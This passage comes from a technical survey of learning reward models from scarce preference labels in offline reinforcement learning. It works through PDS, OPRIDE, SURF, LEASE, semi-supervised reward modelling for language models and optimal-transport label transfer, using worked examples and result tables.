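where $f_j$ is the prediction of network $j$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the ten, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. $\bar r_L$ and $\bar r_U$ are the average predicted rewards of the labelled and unlabelled data. If these averages are 1 and 0.8, $k$ is 5. A very large $k$ turns PDS into UDS. With $k=0$ some caution remains, because the lowest of ten predictions lies about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean.

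Hu and colleagues tested PDS with 50,000 labelled transitions. These are the normalised scores with 100,000 unlabelled ones of very different quality:

| Robot | Labelled | Unlabelled | UDS | Reward predictor | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | expert | random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | random | expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker | expert | random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
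| Walker | random | expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

PDS avoided the worst failures of both alternatives. It beat the plain predictor in nine of the ten tests on these two robots. It also beat the true rewards in nine and tied in the tenth, so its advantage can't come only from more accurate rewards.

For the walker with expert labels and random unlabelled data, PDS scores 39.5 in the main results but 77.6 in an appendix. In the same appendix, a plain predictor that stopped training after two passes through the data scored 39.6, and averaging ten predictors without a penalty scored 18.9. Whether the penalty beats early stopping therefore depends on which PDS score is right.

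On the four Meta-World tasks, PDS averaged 119.1, against 105.5 for the predictor and 113.0 for true rewards. Nearly all of its lead over the predictor came from the drawer-opening task, where the predictor's results varied widely between runs. In AntMaze, PDS beat the predictor by 33 points in one setting and by 0.3 in another, and UDS with selective sharing beat PDS slightly in one setting and clearly in another.

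Using PDS with preferences instead of numeric rewards raises the zero-point problem again. Adding 10 to every predicted reward changes $k$ in the example from 5 to about 0.45 and changes which rewards the floor at 0 cuts off. Someone has to fix the zero point by other means before using the formula.

### OPRIDE: choosing the pairs and shortening the horizon

Yang and colleagues designed OPRIDE for preferences from the start. The algorithm uses uncertainty to choose which pairs to label, looking for those on which its value functions disagree. Once the labels are collected, it is more conservative where value estimates vary.

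1. Train several reward models on the labels collected so far, each on its own random resample of them.
2. For each reward model, learn a value function from the log with IQL.
3. Show a person the pair of trajectories on which two value functions disagree most about the *difference* in value.
4. Add the answer and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Relabel the log with the average of the reward models.
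6. Train the policy with a lower discount factor on the steps where the value estimates vary most.

For trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the disagreement in step 3 is

$$\Big|\big(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

If $V_1$ values the two trajectories at 8 and 4 and $V_2$ values them at 3 and 6, the disagreement is $|5-(-2)|=7$, and either answer to a comparison will contradict one of the functions. If $V_2$ values them at 3 and −1, the disagreement is $|5-5|=0$. Both functions then value the first trajectory 4 points higher than the second and differ only by a constant, so a comparison could not distinguish them.

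OPRL, in contrast, picks pairs on which reward models disagree about which option a person would prefer. Yang and colleagues give an example in which two actions lead to a dead end and have very uncertain immediate rewards, while two others lead to a state with a high return. A method that picks queries by disagreement about reward would ask a person to compare the two dead-end actions, although the best policy takes neither.

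The discount factor is normally 0.99. OPRIDE lowers it to 0.7 on the 30% of steps in each training batch whose value estimates vary most. If such a step has a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 50, its target falls from $1+0.99\times50=50.5$ to $1+0.7\times50=36$. The immediate reward still counts in full, but later rewards count for less.

Lowering the discount factor limits how far reward errors can add up over many steps. At 0.7, the predicted value of the overrated loop is only $1.1/(1-0.7)\approx3.7$ instead of 110. If the value estimates disagree along the loop but agree along the path, the robot will take the path.

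A lower discount factor is pessimistic only if future values are positive. If the next state is worth −50, the target rises from −48.5 to −34, which makes the uncertain step look better. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. A reward model fitted to comparisons can give negative rewards, so its rewards may need to be shifted upward first.

### Results with ten comparisons

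Yang and colleagues gave each method ten scripted labels and trained all the policies with IQL. Each Meta-World log held 1,000 trajectories, 50 from a noisy expert script and 950 from a version of that script that acted at random most of the time. The table gives normalised scores averaged over five runs. IDRL (information-directed reward learning) is an earlier method for choosing queries.

| Method | Ten Meta-World tasks | Six AntMaze tasks |
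|---|---|---|
| OPRL | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Preference Transformer | 31.4 | 50.4 |
| Preference Transformer with PDS | 25.0 | 51.7 |
| IDRL | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |

The PDS penalty lowered the Meta-World average by 6.4 points. The whole drop comes from push-wall, a task in which the robot must push an object around a wall, where the penalty cut the score from 74.8 to 3.4. Without push-wall, the penalty raises the average slightly, from 26.6 to 27.5. Among the remaining tasks, it raised the plate-slide score from 4.9 to 37.3 and lowered the push score from 16.7 to 1.8. In AntMaze, too, the average rose slightly while individual scores rose and fell by larger amounts.

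A policy trained with every reward set to zero scored 81.9 on push-wall, so the penalty must have done more harm there than removing the reward signal would have. The penalised rewards probably ranked poor behaviour above good.

These unfavourable results come from the OPRIDE paper, which proposes a competing method. However, three of the four researchers who developed PDS also worked on that paper, so they knew how to run PDS. The results are better evidence that PDS is unreliable with ten preference labels than that penalising uncertain rewards never works.

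Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on 24 Meta-World tasks. It had the highest score on 18 and tied for the highest on another, but did clearly worse than Preference Transformer on basketball (61.4 against 80.7). They also recruited 15 people to compare clips from five Atari games, each making 50 comparisons per game. OPRIDE scored highest in all five games, and adding PDS to Preference Transformer lowered its score in four.

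Ten comparisons are often too few even for OPRIDE. On the hammer task it scored 50.3 with ten, 75.9 with twenty and 79.9 with a hundred.

### Separating the discount from the queries

OPRIDE changes both the queries and the discount factor, so its overall score doesn't show which of the two matters. The ablation, which tests the parts separately, covers seven Meta-World tasks:

| Task | Preference Transformer | PDS, random queries | Lower discount, random queries | Lower discount, reward disagreement | OPRIDE |
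|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin-picking | 31.9 | 53.4 | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Button-press-wall | 58.8 | 59.4 | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Door-close | 65.1 | 62.4 | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Faucet-close | 57.8 | 46.2 | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Peg-insert-side | 16.8 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach | 82.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 8.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 45.8 | 46.6 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

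On bin-picking, lowering the discount factor more than doubled the score, and OPRIDE's queries added another 21 points. Averaged over the seven tasks, the lower discount factor added about 12 points and the queries about 25. Most of the gain from the queries came from peg insertion and sweeping, where the lower discount factor alone left scores below 30. IDRL's score of 57.0 on the ten main tasks, reached without OPRIDE's discount rule, also suggests that the choice of queries matters. Pace and colleagues say research on IDRL found that queries should narrow the set of policies that might be best.

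Yang and colleagues did not test OPRIDE's queries with the usual discount factor. In their closest test, they lowered it only to 0.95 on the uncertain steps, and ran it on the first four tasks in the table. The average score was 71.0, compared with 84.7 for full OPRIDE, 70.2 for the lower discount with random queries and 53.4 for Preference Transformer. OPRIDE's queries and the lower discount therefore seem to help by similar amounts on these four tasks.

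The settings 0.7 and 30% gave the best results on all four tasks. Yang and colleagues call performance robust to the choice of discount factor, but the bin-picking score ranged from 70.9 to 93.3 over the values they tried. Finding the best setting requires running policies in the environment, which an offline learner can't do. A smoother rule, in which the discount factor falls gradually as the variance rises, gave similar scores.

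The paper also compares penalising the reward with penalising the discount within OPRIDE. However, the figures for the reward penalty are identical to those for PDS with random queries, while the discount version uses OPRIDE's queries, so the comparison changes both the penalty and the queries. The table above gives a fair comparison, with random queries for both methods, and there the lower discount scores 58.1 against 46.6 for the reward penalty.

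### Simulated trajectories and restricted actions

Pace and colleagues penalise both kinds of uncertainty in a single objective. Their method, Sim-OPRL, looks for the policy with the highest average of

$$\hat R(\tau)-u_R(\tau)-u_T(\tau)$$

over trajectories $\tau$ simulated in a learned model of the world. The penalty $u_R$ is the largest difference in reward between any two reward functions that fit the labels. The penalty $u_T$ does the same for models of the world, scaled by the largest possible return.

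In the cup example, the two reward estimates for the upside-down cup were 2 and −1, so $u_R$ is 3. Subtracting this penalty lowers even the higher estimate from 2 to −1, so the robot leaves the cup upright.

Sim-OPRL is optimistic when it chooses queries. It asks people to compare simulated trajectories that could help identify the best policy, including ones that no recording contains. Pace and colleagues report that this works better than comparing recorded trajectories. The method also relies on the simulation, since we may learn little about the real robot from an answer about an impossible trajectory.

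A simpler approach fits the reward as usual, then restricts the policy to actions that the log supports. This prevents the policy from exploiting false rewards for unfamiliar actions and narrows the search. But it wouldn't remove the overrated loop, which consists entirely of recorded actions. The restriction also adds less to IQL, which already avoids evaluating unrecorded actions.

### When every model makes the same mistake

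PDS and OPRIDE both assume that the members of an ensemble disagree where they are wrong. To see where this can fail, write the prediction of member $j$ as

$$f_j=r+b+e_j,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all members share and $e_j$ is the member's own error. The spread of the predictions measures only the $e_j$. A shared error of any size leaves it unchanged.

Ensemble members that learn from the same ten labels can easily make the same error. In the cup example, every comparison was between a cup on the table and an upright cup on the shelf. Three networks might all learn that the shelf is good and give an upside-down cup there rewards of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their standard deviation is about 0.08, so PDS with $k=5$ would use a reward of about 0.6, even though the true reward is −1 if the owner wants to pour coffee.

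The linear version of PDS would handle this case better if "upside down" is one of its features. No labelled step contains that feature, so the penalty for it is large whatever the fitted weights are. The formula accounts for every reward function that fits the labels, while an ensemble contains only the few found in training.

OPRIDE's ensemble has especially little variety because it contains only two reward models, which share every layer except the last to save computing time. If the shared layers don't distinguish an upright cup from an upside-down one, the two models can't disagree about that difference. Resampling adds some variety, since a random draw of ten labels with replacement contains only about 6.5 different ones on average, but it can't help when all ten labels omit the same thing.

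Disagreement can also appear where the models are correct. Comparisons don't fix the scale of the reward, so one value function might rate two states at 100 and 10 while another rates them at 120 and 12. Both rank the first state higher, but their estimates differ far more for that state. OPRIDE would then wrongly lower the discount factor there. Its rule also marks 30% of every batch as uncertain, regardless of how uncertain the models are.

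The policy scores test the assumption only indirectly. Lowering the discount factor on high-variance steps helped with random queries, but a shorter horizon might have helped whichever steps it was applied to. Yang and colleagues' ablation doesn't include a run that lowers the discount factor on a random 30% of steps, which would separate the two explanations. In a simulator, where the true reward is available, researchers could also check directly whether large errors coincide with large disagreement.

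A shared mistake also affects the choice of queries. If both value functions overrate the upside-down cup by the same amount, comparing it with an upright one scores zero for disagreement, and OPRIDE will rank other pairs higher. Randomly chosen pairs would sometimes include an upside-down cup. The same weakness affects algorithms that accept a pseudo-label because ensemble members agree on it.

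## Training a reward model on its own predicted preferences

Self-training starts from the same reward model as the uncertainty penalties but relies more on its predictions. It trains the model on its own confident predictions as if they were human labels, rather than discounting unfamiliar ones. These pseudo-labels require no annotation, but they add no new human judgement because they come only from what the model has already learned from the few human labels.

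### Predict, filter, retrain

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, adapted the idea from image classification. Each training step of their method works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs and a batch of unlabelled pairs four times as large.
2. For each unlabelled pair, compute the probability $p$ that a person would prefer the first segment. The pseudo-label $\hat y$ is 1 if $p$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The confidence $c$ is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.
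3. Discard every unlabelled pair whose confidence does not exceed a threshold $\tau$.
4. Update the reward model on both batches.

Write $\ell$ for the Bradley–Terry loss on a single pair. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[\ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[\mathbf{1}(c>\tau)\;\ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\hat y)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(c>\tau)$ is 1 for pairs that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the pseudo-labels. With $\tau=0.99$, a pair with $p=0.996$ enters with the label 1, a pair with $p=0.003$ enters with the label 0, and a pair with $p=0.7$ stays out. Because the model recomputes its predictions at every step, a pair can enter, leave or change sides as training goes on.

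Training on predicted preferences can help because it spreads labels along chains of similar clips. Suppose people preferred a clip of a gripper closing on a handle to a clip of it closing on air. The model predicts the same preference for a nearly identical pair with high confidence, trains on that prediction, and becomes more confident about a third pair that resembles the second. The predicted labels are correct as long as the same preference holds for each new pair in the chain. In the cup example, a chain that runs from upright cups through tilted ones would end up training the model to prefer an upside-down cup to one on the table, which is wrong if the owner wants the cup to hold coffee.

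Park and colleagues also get more training data from each label by cropping. They take a labelled pair of 60-step clips, pick a random length between 45 and 55 steps, and cut a piece of that length from each clip, with separate random starting points. The cropped pair keeps the original label. One labelled pair yields 1,441 different croppings, but they overlap so much that they are far less informative than 1,441 separate labels. Both pieces must be the same length because the model compares summed rewards. At 0.1 per step, 55 steps would score one point more than 45 steps of identical behaviour.

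Cropping assumes that people would give the same answer for a slightly shifted or shortened clip. That is reasonable for walking, where any second looks much like the next. It fails if a robot drops a cup in the third step and the crop starts at the tenth.

For unlabelled pairs, the reward model predicts the label from the full clips and then trains on cropped versions. Training on the full clips would have little effect when the model already predicts the label with 0.99 confidence, because the loss is only 0.01. If the model assigns that label a lower probability on the cropped clips, the loss is larger, and training brings the two predictions closer together.

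### Results when people keep answering

SURF was built for learning with interaction. It adds pseudo-labels and cropping to an earlier method, PEBBLE. In PEBBLE, a robot acts in a simulator, and a teacher compares clips of its recent behaviour at regular intervals. After each update, the reward model relabels all past experience. Park and colleagues tested SURF with a scripted teacher and five runs per task.

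On Meta-World's window-opening task, SURF with 400 comparisons matched a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE needed 2,500 comparisons to do the same, according to its own paper. With the same number of labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six Meta-World tasks tried, and it matched the policy trained on the true reward on four. It also improved performance on three locomotion tasks with budgets of 100 or 1,000 comparisons. With camera images as input and 200 comparisons, it performed almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward on one walking task.

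On a walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped on their own, and combining them helped most. When Park and colleagues varied the number of labels from 50 to 400, the gain was largest at 50 and 100. This suggests that self-training suits scarce labels, though the test did not go below 50, and the teacher was still answering new questions while the robot learned.

The threshold was 0.999 for three tasks and 0.99 for the others. Thresholds of 0.97 and above worked about equally well on the walking task, while 0.95, the usual value in image classification, did worse. Park and colleagues suggest that the best threshold is higher here because there are only two possible answers. Performance also dropped slightly when the unlabelled batch was seven times the size of the labelled one, which they attribute to overfitting the unlabelled data.

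### Confidence without knowledge

A confidence threshold is a demand on the gap between two summed rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, confidence exceeds $\tau$ when the gap exceeds $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$:

| Threshold | Gap between the two sums | Gap per step for 50-step segments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.14 |

The reward model in SURF gives each step a value between −1 and 1, so two steps can differ by as much as 2. The strictest threshold in the table requires an average difference of only 0.14 per step.

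Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.95 and the model predicts a reward gap of 1.5 between two segments. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})\approx0.82$, so the pair is left out of the training set. Doubling every reward the model assigns adds no information about the task and leaves the order of every pair of segments unchanged. But it raises the gap to 3.0 and the confidence to just over 0.95, so the pair is added to the training set with the model's predicted preference as its label.

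Ordinary training inflates rewards in this way because the Bradley–Terry loss on consistent preference labels keeps falling as the reward gaps between labelled segments grow. The gaps between unlabelled segments tend to grow too.

Suppose the model makes 100 predictions with a gap of 1.5, and 82 are right, as its confidence implies. After the doubling, all 100 enter the training set with a confidence of 0.95. About five labels should be wrong at that confidence, but 18 are. Training on these labels widens all 100 gaps, which increases the model's confidence in the 18 errors and pushes similar pairs over the threshold with the wrong label. This is called *confirmation bias*. A self-trained model strengthens its own mistakes because it treats its confident predictions as evidence that they are correct.

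A stricter threshold only delays the process, since multiplying the rewards by 4.6 would turn the same gap of 1.5 into a predicted probability of 0.999. The filter works if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Checking calibration requires labelled pairs that the model has not trained on, and someone with ten labels can hardly spare any.

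Unlike a fixed log, interaction with a teacher provides a way to correct the reward model's wrong predictions. PEBBLE and SURF query the teacher about pairs on which the members of an ensemble disagree, so some of these errors get corrected. When the model predicts a preference with a confidence of 0.99, a pseudo-label widens the gap between the two predicted returns with a loss slope of 0.01, while a human label that contradicts the prediction narrows the gap with a slope of 0.99. One human correction therefore offsets about 99 pseudo-labels on the same pair.

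### Ten labels and a fixed log

Luu and colleagues ran SURF offline with ten labels per task and compared it with the labels-only baseline, training all policies with IQL. They used the original code and tried both original thresholds, 0.99 and 0.999. The table also includes their scores for policies trained with every reward set to zero and with the true reward. The ± values are standard deviations over five runs.

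| Dataset | All rewards zero | Labels only | SURF | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 28.0 | 36.5 ± 15.4 | 9.3 ± 0.6 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 89.1 ± 18.4 | 65.5 ± 17.0 | 104.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.4 | 32.4 ± 27.1 | 64.9 ± 9.4 | 72.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100.7 | 103.4 ± 7.0 | 103.2 ± 15.1 | 109.9 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 36.8 ± 13.2 | 74.4 ± 10.3 | 79.2 |
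| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 36.0 ± 13.6 | 57.6 ± 15.7 | 83.2 |
| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 15.2 ± 5.9 | 23.2 ± 5.9 | 56.0 |
| Sweep into a hole | 46.6 | 36.0 ± 8.0 | 40.8 ± 4.7 | 65.6 |

Self-training cut the hopper's medium-replay score to a quarter of the baseline and doubled the walker's. It raised all four Meta-World scores. The paper reports that their average rose from 31.0 to 51.0, but the four scores in the table average 49.0. With five runs, the clearest changes are the hopper's drop and the gain on door-opening. The gain on sweeping could easily be due to chance.

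Luu and colleagues attribute the hopper results to confirmation bias, in which a reward model with so little supervision learns from its own inaccurate pseudo-labels. The medium-replay score of 9.3 fits this account well. Policies trained with no reward and with random rewards scored 28.0 and 48.2, while reversing the sign of the true reward gave 0.6. If self-training had only made the reward less informative, the policy should have scored about as well as those with no reward or random rewards. Its score was closer to that of the reversed reward, so the learned reward probably ranked much of the poor behaviour above the good. All five runs ended close to 9.3, which also suggests a systematic cause rather than a few unlucky starting weights.

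But the explanation is untested, because the paper doesn't report how many of SURF's pseudo-labels were wrong. The explanation also doesn't account for why self-training didn't hurt the walker. The hopper's medium-expert score fell from a respectable 89.1 and the walker's medium-replay score rose from 32.4, although one might expect self-training to help a model that starts well and hurt one that starts badly. The baseline's policy score may be a poor guide to how accurately its reward model ranks pairs. With ten labels, the walker's baseline scores varied widely between runs, so some of its reward models may have been good to begin with. The scores varied much less with self-training.

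Several other differences between the tasks could contribute. Only the hopper's medium-replay data had human labels, and mistaken or inconsistent answers may have started the fall there. They can't explain the fall on the hopper's medium-expert data, which had scripted labels like all the other datasets.

Reward scale is another possible explanation. For their own reward models, Luu and colleagues limited the output to between −1 and 1 on Meta-World but left it unlimited on D4RL, so rewards could inflate there. Using the same settings for the SURF runs would favour Meta-World, but Luu and colleagues don't report whether they did, and the original SURF experiments used the limit throughout. The walker's data also comes from D4RL, so the limit could not be the full explanation.

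Inflated rewards may also harm policy training. IQL weights each action it imitates by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. With the D4RL setting of $\beta=3$, an action with an advantage $Q-V$ of 0.5 gets a weight of about 4.5. If self-training doubles all the rewards, the advantage doubles and the weight rises to about 20, so the policy concentrates much more on the favoured actions, including those overrated by the reward model. Rescaling the rewards before policy training would prevent this.

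The Meta-World gains look less impressive when compared with the zero-reward column. With ten labels, the labels-only reward was worse than no reward on all four tasks. SURF made up most of that loss, but a policy trained with every reward set to zero still did better on three of the four tasks. The self-trained reward clearly beat zero reward only on door-opening.

A simple experiment could settle much of this. These simulators provide the true rewards, so a researcher could count the wrong pseudo-labels throughout training and check whether they increase on the hopper and disappear on the walker.

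### Pairs that nobody recorded

SURF takes its unlabelled pairs from recorded behaviour. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, generate new ones with a learned simulator. They also add a filter meant to catch wrong pseudo-labels that pass a test of confidence:

1. Train seven models of how the world responds to actions on the log, and keep the best five.
2. Train three reward models on the human labels.
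3. Let the current policy act inside the learned simulator, and collect pairs of simulated trajectories.
4. Label each pair with the average prediction of the three reward models.
5. Keep the pair if the average confidence is above $\kappa_p$ and the standard deviation of the three predicted probabilities is below $\kappa_\tau$.
6. Retrain the reward models on the human labels and the surviving pairs, continue training the policy with CQL or IQL, and return to step 3.

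The confidence threshold $\kappa_p$ was 0.85 for locomotion and 0.95 for manipulation. The limit on disagreement $\kappa_\tau$ was 0.05 with CQL and 0.08 with IQL. If three models predict probabilities of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for a pair, it is added to the locomotion data. If they predict 0.75, 0.95 and 0.99, the average of 0.90 is high enough, but the pair is excluded because the standard deviation is about 0.10, above both limits.

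The second filter is also vulnerable to inflated rewards. Doubling every reward in the rejected example changes the three probabilities to 0.90, 0.997 and 0.9999. Their standard deviation falls to about 0.05, because probabilities near 1 can differ only slightly, and the pair passes the IQL limit even though the models' rewards now differ by twice as much. Measuring disagreement on the reward gaps, after putting the models on a common scale, would avoid this, but it would still miss an error that all three models share.

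One advantage of generating pairs from the current policy is that, if the policy has begun to exploit a false reward, the simulated trajectories will contain that behaviour. In an interactive method, a person would see it and object, but LEASE labels the pairs with the same reward model that made the mistake.

### An error bound with an unknown in it

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's expected loss on new pairs. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

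$$\mathcal{L}_R \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{L}}_R + \eta\,\Omega + 4\hat{\mathfrak{R}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}.$$

$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_R$ is the loss on all training pairs, both human-labelled and pseudo-labelled. $\eta$ is the largest fraction of pseudo-labels that can be wrong, and $\Omega$ is the largest loss on any pair. The *Rademacher complexity* $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}$ measures how well the class of reward models could fit random noise. $N_l$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs.

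In the formula, self-training reduces the last term but adds error from wrong pseudo-labels. With $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.41 for 100 labelled pairs, and adding 9,900 pseudo-labelled pairs reduces it by 0.37, to 0.04. A prediction made with 0.95 confidence has a loss of 3.0 if the truth is the opposite, so $\Omega$ is at least 3.0. If one pseudo-label in eight is wrong, $\eta\,\Omega$ is at least 0.375. This cancels the 0.37 reduction, although the complexity term should also shrink with more pairs.

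The bound is more useful for this comparison than as a guarantee. Computing $\eta$ requires the true labels, and the training loss doesn't measure it, because a model always agrees with its own pseudo-labels when it assigns them. The proof also assumes that the pairs are independent draws from one distribution. In LEASE, the policy generates the extra pairs and the reward model selects them, so they are not a random sample of pairs a person would have judged.

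A second theorem bounds how much worse the final policy can perform than the policy that generated the logged data. The reward term in this bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of human comparisons. The theorem assumes a reward model trained on those comparisons alone, but Liu and colleagues argue informally that accurate pseudo-labels would tighten the bound.

### What LEASE gains from 100 labels

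The experiments used 100 comparisons per task, ten times as many as the SURF test on the hopper. Crowd workers had supplied the labels for six locomotion datasets, and a scripted teacher those for six datasets in which a simulated robot hand twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The normalised scores are averages over six datasets, with three runs each:

| Tasks and offline algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
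|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

LEASE improved all four averages, and in two of the four rows it closed the gap between 100 and 2,000 labels entirely or to within a tenth of a point. However, about two thirds of the locomotion gain with CQL came from the walker's medium-expert data, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18.1. The figures for 2,000 labels come from another research group's paper, so some of the differences may be due to implementation. For example, on one of the pen datasets, IQL scored 50.2 with 2,000 labels and 67.3 with 100, and the extra 1,900 labels are unlikely to have lowered the score.

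With IQL on locomotion, having fewer human labels lowered scores most on two medium-expert datasets, and LEASE recovered almost none of the loss. On the hopper dataset, the score was 94.3 with 2,000 labels, 56.0 with 100 labels and 55.9 with LEASE. On the dataset for a two-legged running robot, the corresponding scores were 91.0, 59.1 and 60.2. Liu and colleagues explain that expert data covers a narrow range of behaviour, so the simulated pairs are narrow too.

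LEASE scored nearly as well with 20 labels as with 100. Its scores were 63.6 and 64.4 on locomotion with CQL, and 68.6 and 71.3 for the robot hand with IQL. Liu and colleagues say this is mainly because the rewards in D4RL are simple enough to learn from a few comparisons.

Without the filter, the reward model's predictions shrank into a narrow range and matched the true reward less well than the predictions of a model trained on the 100 labels alone. On the running robot's medium-expert data with IQL, unfiltered pseudo-labels lowered the score from 59.1 to 54.5, while filtered ones raised it to 60.2.

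It is less clear how the filter achieves this, because it hardly changes the accuracy of the labels. On the three expert datasets for the robot hand, 85.4% of pseudo-labels were right with no filter, 86.0% with the confidence test alone, 85.1% with the disagreement test alone and 87.4% with both. The improvements claimed in the paper's text are larger than its table supports. With both tests, about one label in eight was still wrong, even though the confidence threshold for these tasks was 0.95. A calibrated model would have been wrong at most once in twenty, so this is direct evidence of the overconfidence described in the doubling example.

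### The same procedure on written answers

Human preference labels are also scarce for language models, since people must compare two answers to the same prompt. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, used almost the same steps as SURF. They fine-tuned a language model to read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, kept the pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, retrained, and repeated the cycle three times. Each round started again from the human labels and relabelled everything else, so later rounds could remove early mistakes.

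They trained Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on one sixteenth of the available labels. Over three rounds of self-training, its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons, rose from 68.8% to 84.2%, close to the 86.2% it reached with all the labels. For a smaller model, Gemma 2B, He and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy. After training on a quarter of the labels, the model was underconfident in the middle of the range, and three rounds of self-training brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. Its confidence rose because its predictions had improved, unlike in the doubling example.

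Much of the contrast with the hopper arises because this network started with 43,750 labels, one sixteenth of the data, and had already learned a great deal from text. He et al. warn that a model trained on too few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels and spread its errors, though they expect the threshold to limit this.

Self-training can reinforce a bias even in a model that starts well, and average accuracy can hide this. He and colleagues gave another of their models, PairRM, no further labels because it had already been trained to compare answers. Self-training raised its overall accuracy from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, worse than guessing. They trace such drops to answer length, since the easier chat questions reward long answers and the difficult ones reward short ones. A model biased towards long answers will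 label them as better, and training on those labels strengthens the bias. Llama 3 did not show this drop, and its accuracy on the same set rose from 40.8% to 59.2%.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, replace the fixed confidence threshold with one they compute from the labelled data. Their unlabelled data consists of single answers rather than pairs. They use the language model itself as the reward model, scoring an answer by the average log-probability of its words. They estimate how the scores of preferred and rejected answers are distributed, and place a cut-off $\hat\delta$ where it would misclassify the fewest answers. They treat unlabelled answers above the cut-off as good and the rest as bad.

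If preferred answers score about 3 and rejected ones about 1, with equal spread and equal numbers, the cut-off is 2. Doubling every reward moves the scores to 6 and 2 and the cut-off to 4, so every answer keeps its pseudo-label. Reward inflation alone therefore adds no new pseudo-labels, which is an advantage over a fixed threshold. However, every unlabelled answer gets a pseudo-label, even those that score very close to the cut-off.

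Lee and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, a cut-off separates all preferred from all rejected answers if the two groups' average scores are far enough apart. This condition is demanding, since with ten labelled pairs, a failure probability of 5% and a spread of 1 in each group, the averages must differ by about 6.9. The theorem covers only the labelled answers, which a model can separate perfectly by memorising them while still misjudging others.

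Training starts with all the weight on the human comparisons, to limit the damage from early mistakes, and gradually shifts it to the pseudo-labels until the human comparisons are weighted by their share of the data. Lee and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way on 1% of UltraFeedback, a large collection of compared answers, consistently beat strong existing methods that used 10% of it.

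## Copying preferences from labelled to similar unlabelled trajectories

Self-training goes wrong when a reward model is trained on its own mistakes. Pseudo-labels can instead come from a fixed measure of how similar two clips look, which doesn't depend on the reward model. If people preferred a clip of a gripper lifting a banana to one of it closing beside the banana, then they would probably also prefer a clip that resembles the first to one that resembles the second. Because the measure doesn't change during training, a wrong pseudo-label can't produce more wrong ones, and inflated rewards don't cause extra pairs to be added.

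Luu and colleagues built VOTP (video-based optimal transport preference) on this idea. An earlier method, *PEARL* (2023), used optimal transport to transfer preference labels from old tasks to a new task without labels. VOTP transfers labels within a single task and compares videos.

### Matching clips by optimal transport

VOTP passes every clip through S3D, a neural network that other researchers trained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activities. S3D turns each clip into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the distance between two embeddings measures how different the clips are. VOTP does not train S3D further.

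The next step matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones. Picture an equal pile of sand at each of the $N$ labelled clips and an equal hole at each of $M$ unlabelled clips, with just enough sand to fill the holes. *Optimal transport* finds the cheapest way to move all the sand, where moving a grain costs the distance it travels. If $c(i,k)$ is the distance from labelled clip $i$ to unlabelled clip $k$, and $\mu_{ik}$ is the amount of sand that goes from one to the other, the plan solves

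$$\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{M}c(i,k)\,\mu_{ik}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_k\mu_{ik}=\frac1N,\quad\sum_i\mu_{ik}=\frac1M.$$

VOTP records the human answers in a *preference matrix* $R$. The entry $R_{ij}$ is −1 if the person preferred clip $i$ to clip $j$, 1 if they preferred $j$, and 0 if they called it a tie or never compared the two. The score for two unlabelled clips A and B is

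$$S(A,B)=\sum_{i,j}R_{ij}\,\big(\mu_{iA}\,\mu_{jB}-\mu_{iB}\,\mu_{jA}\big).$$

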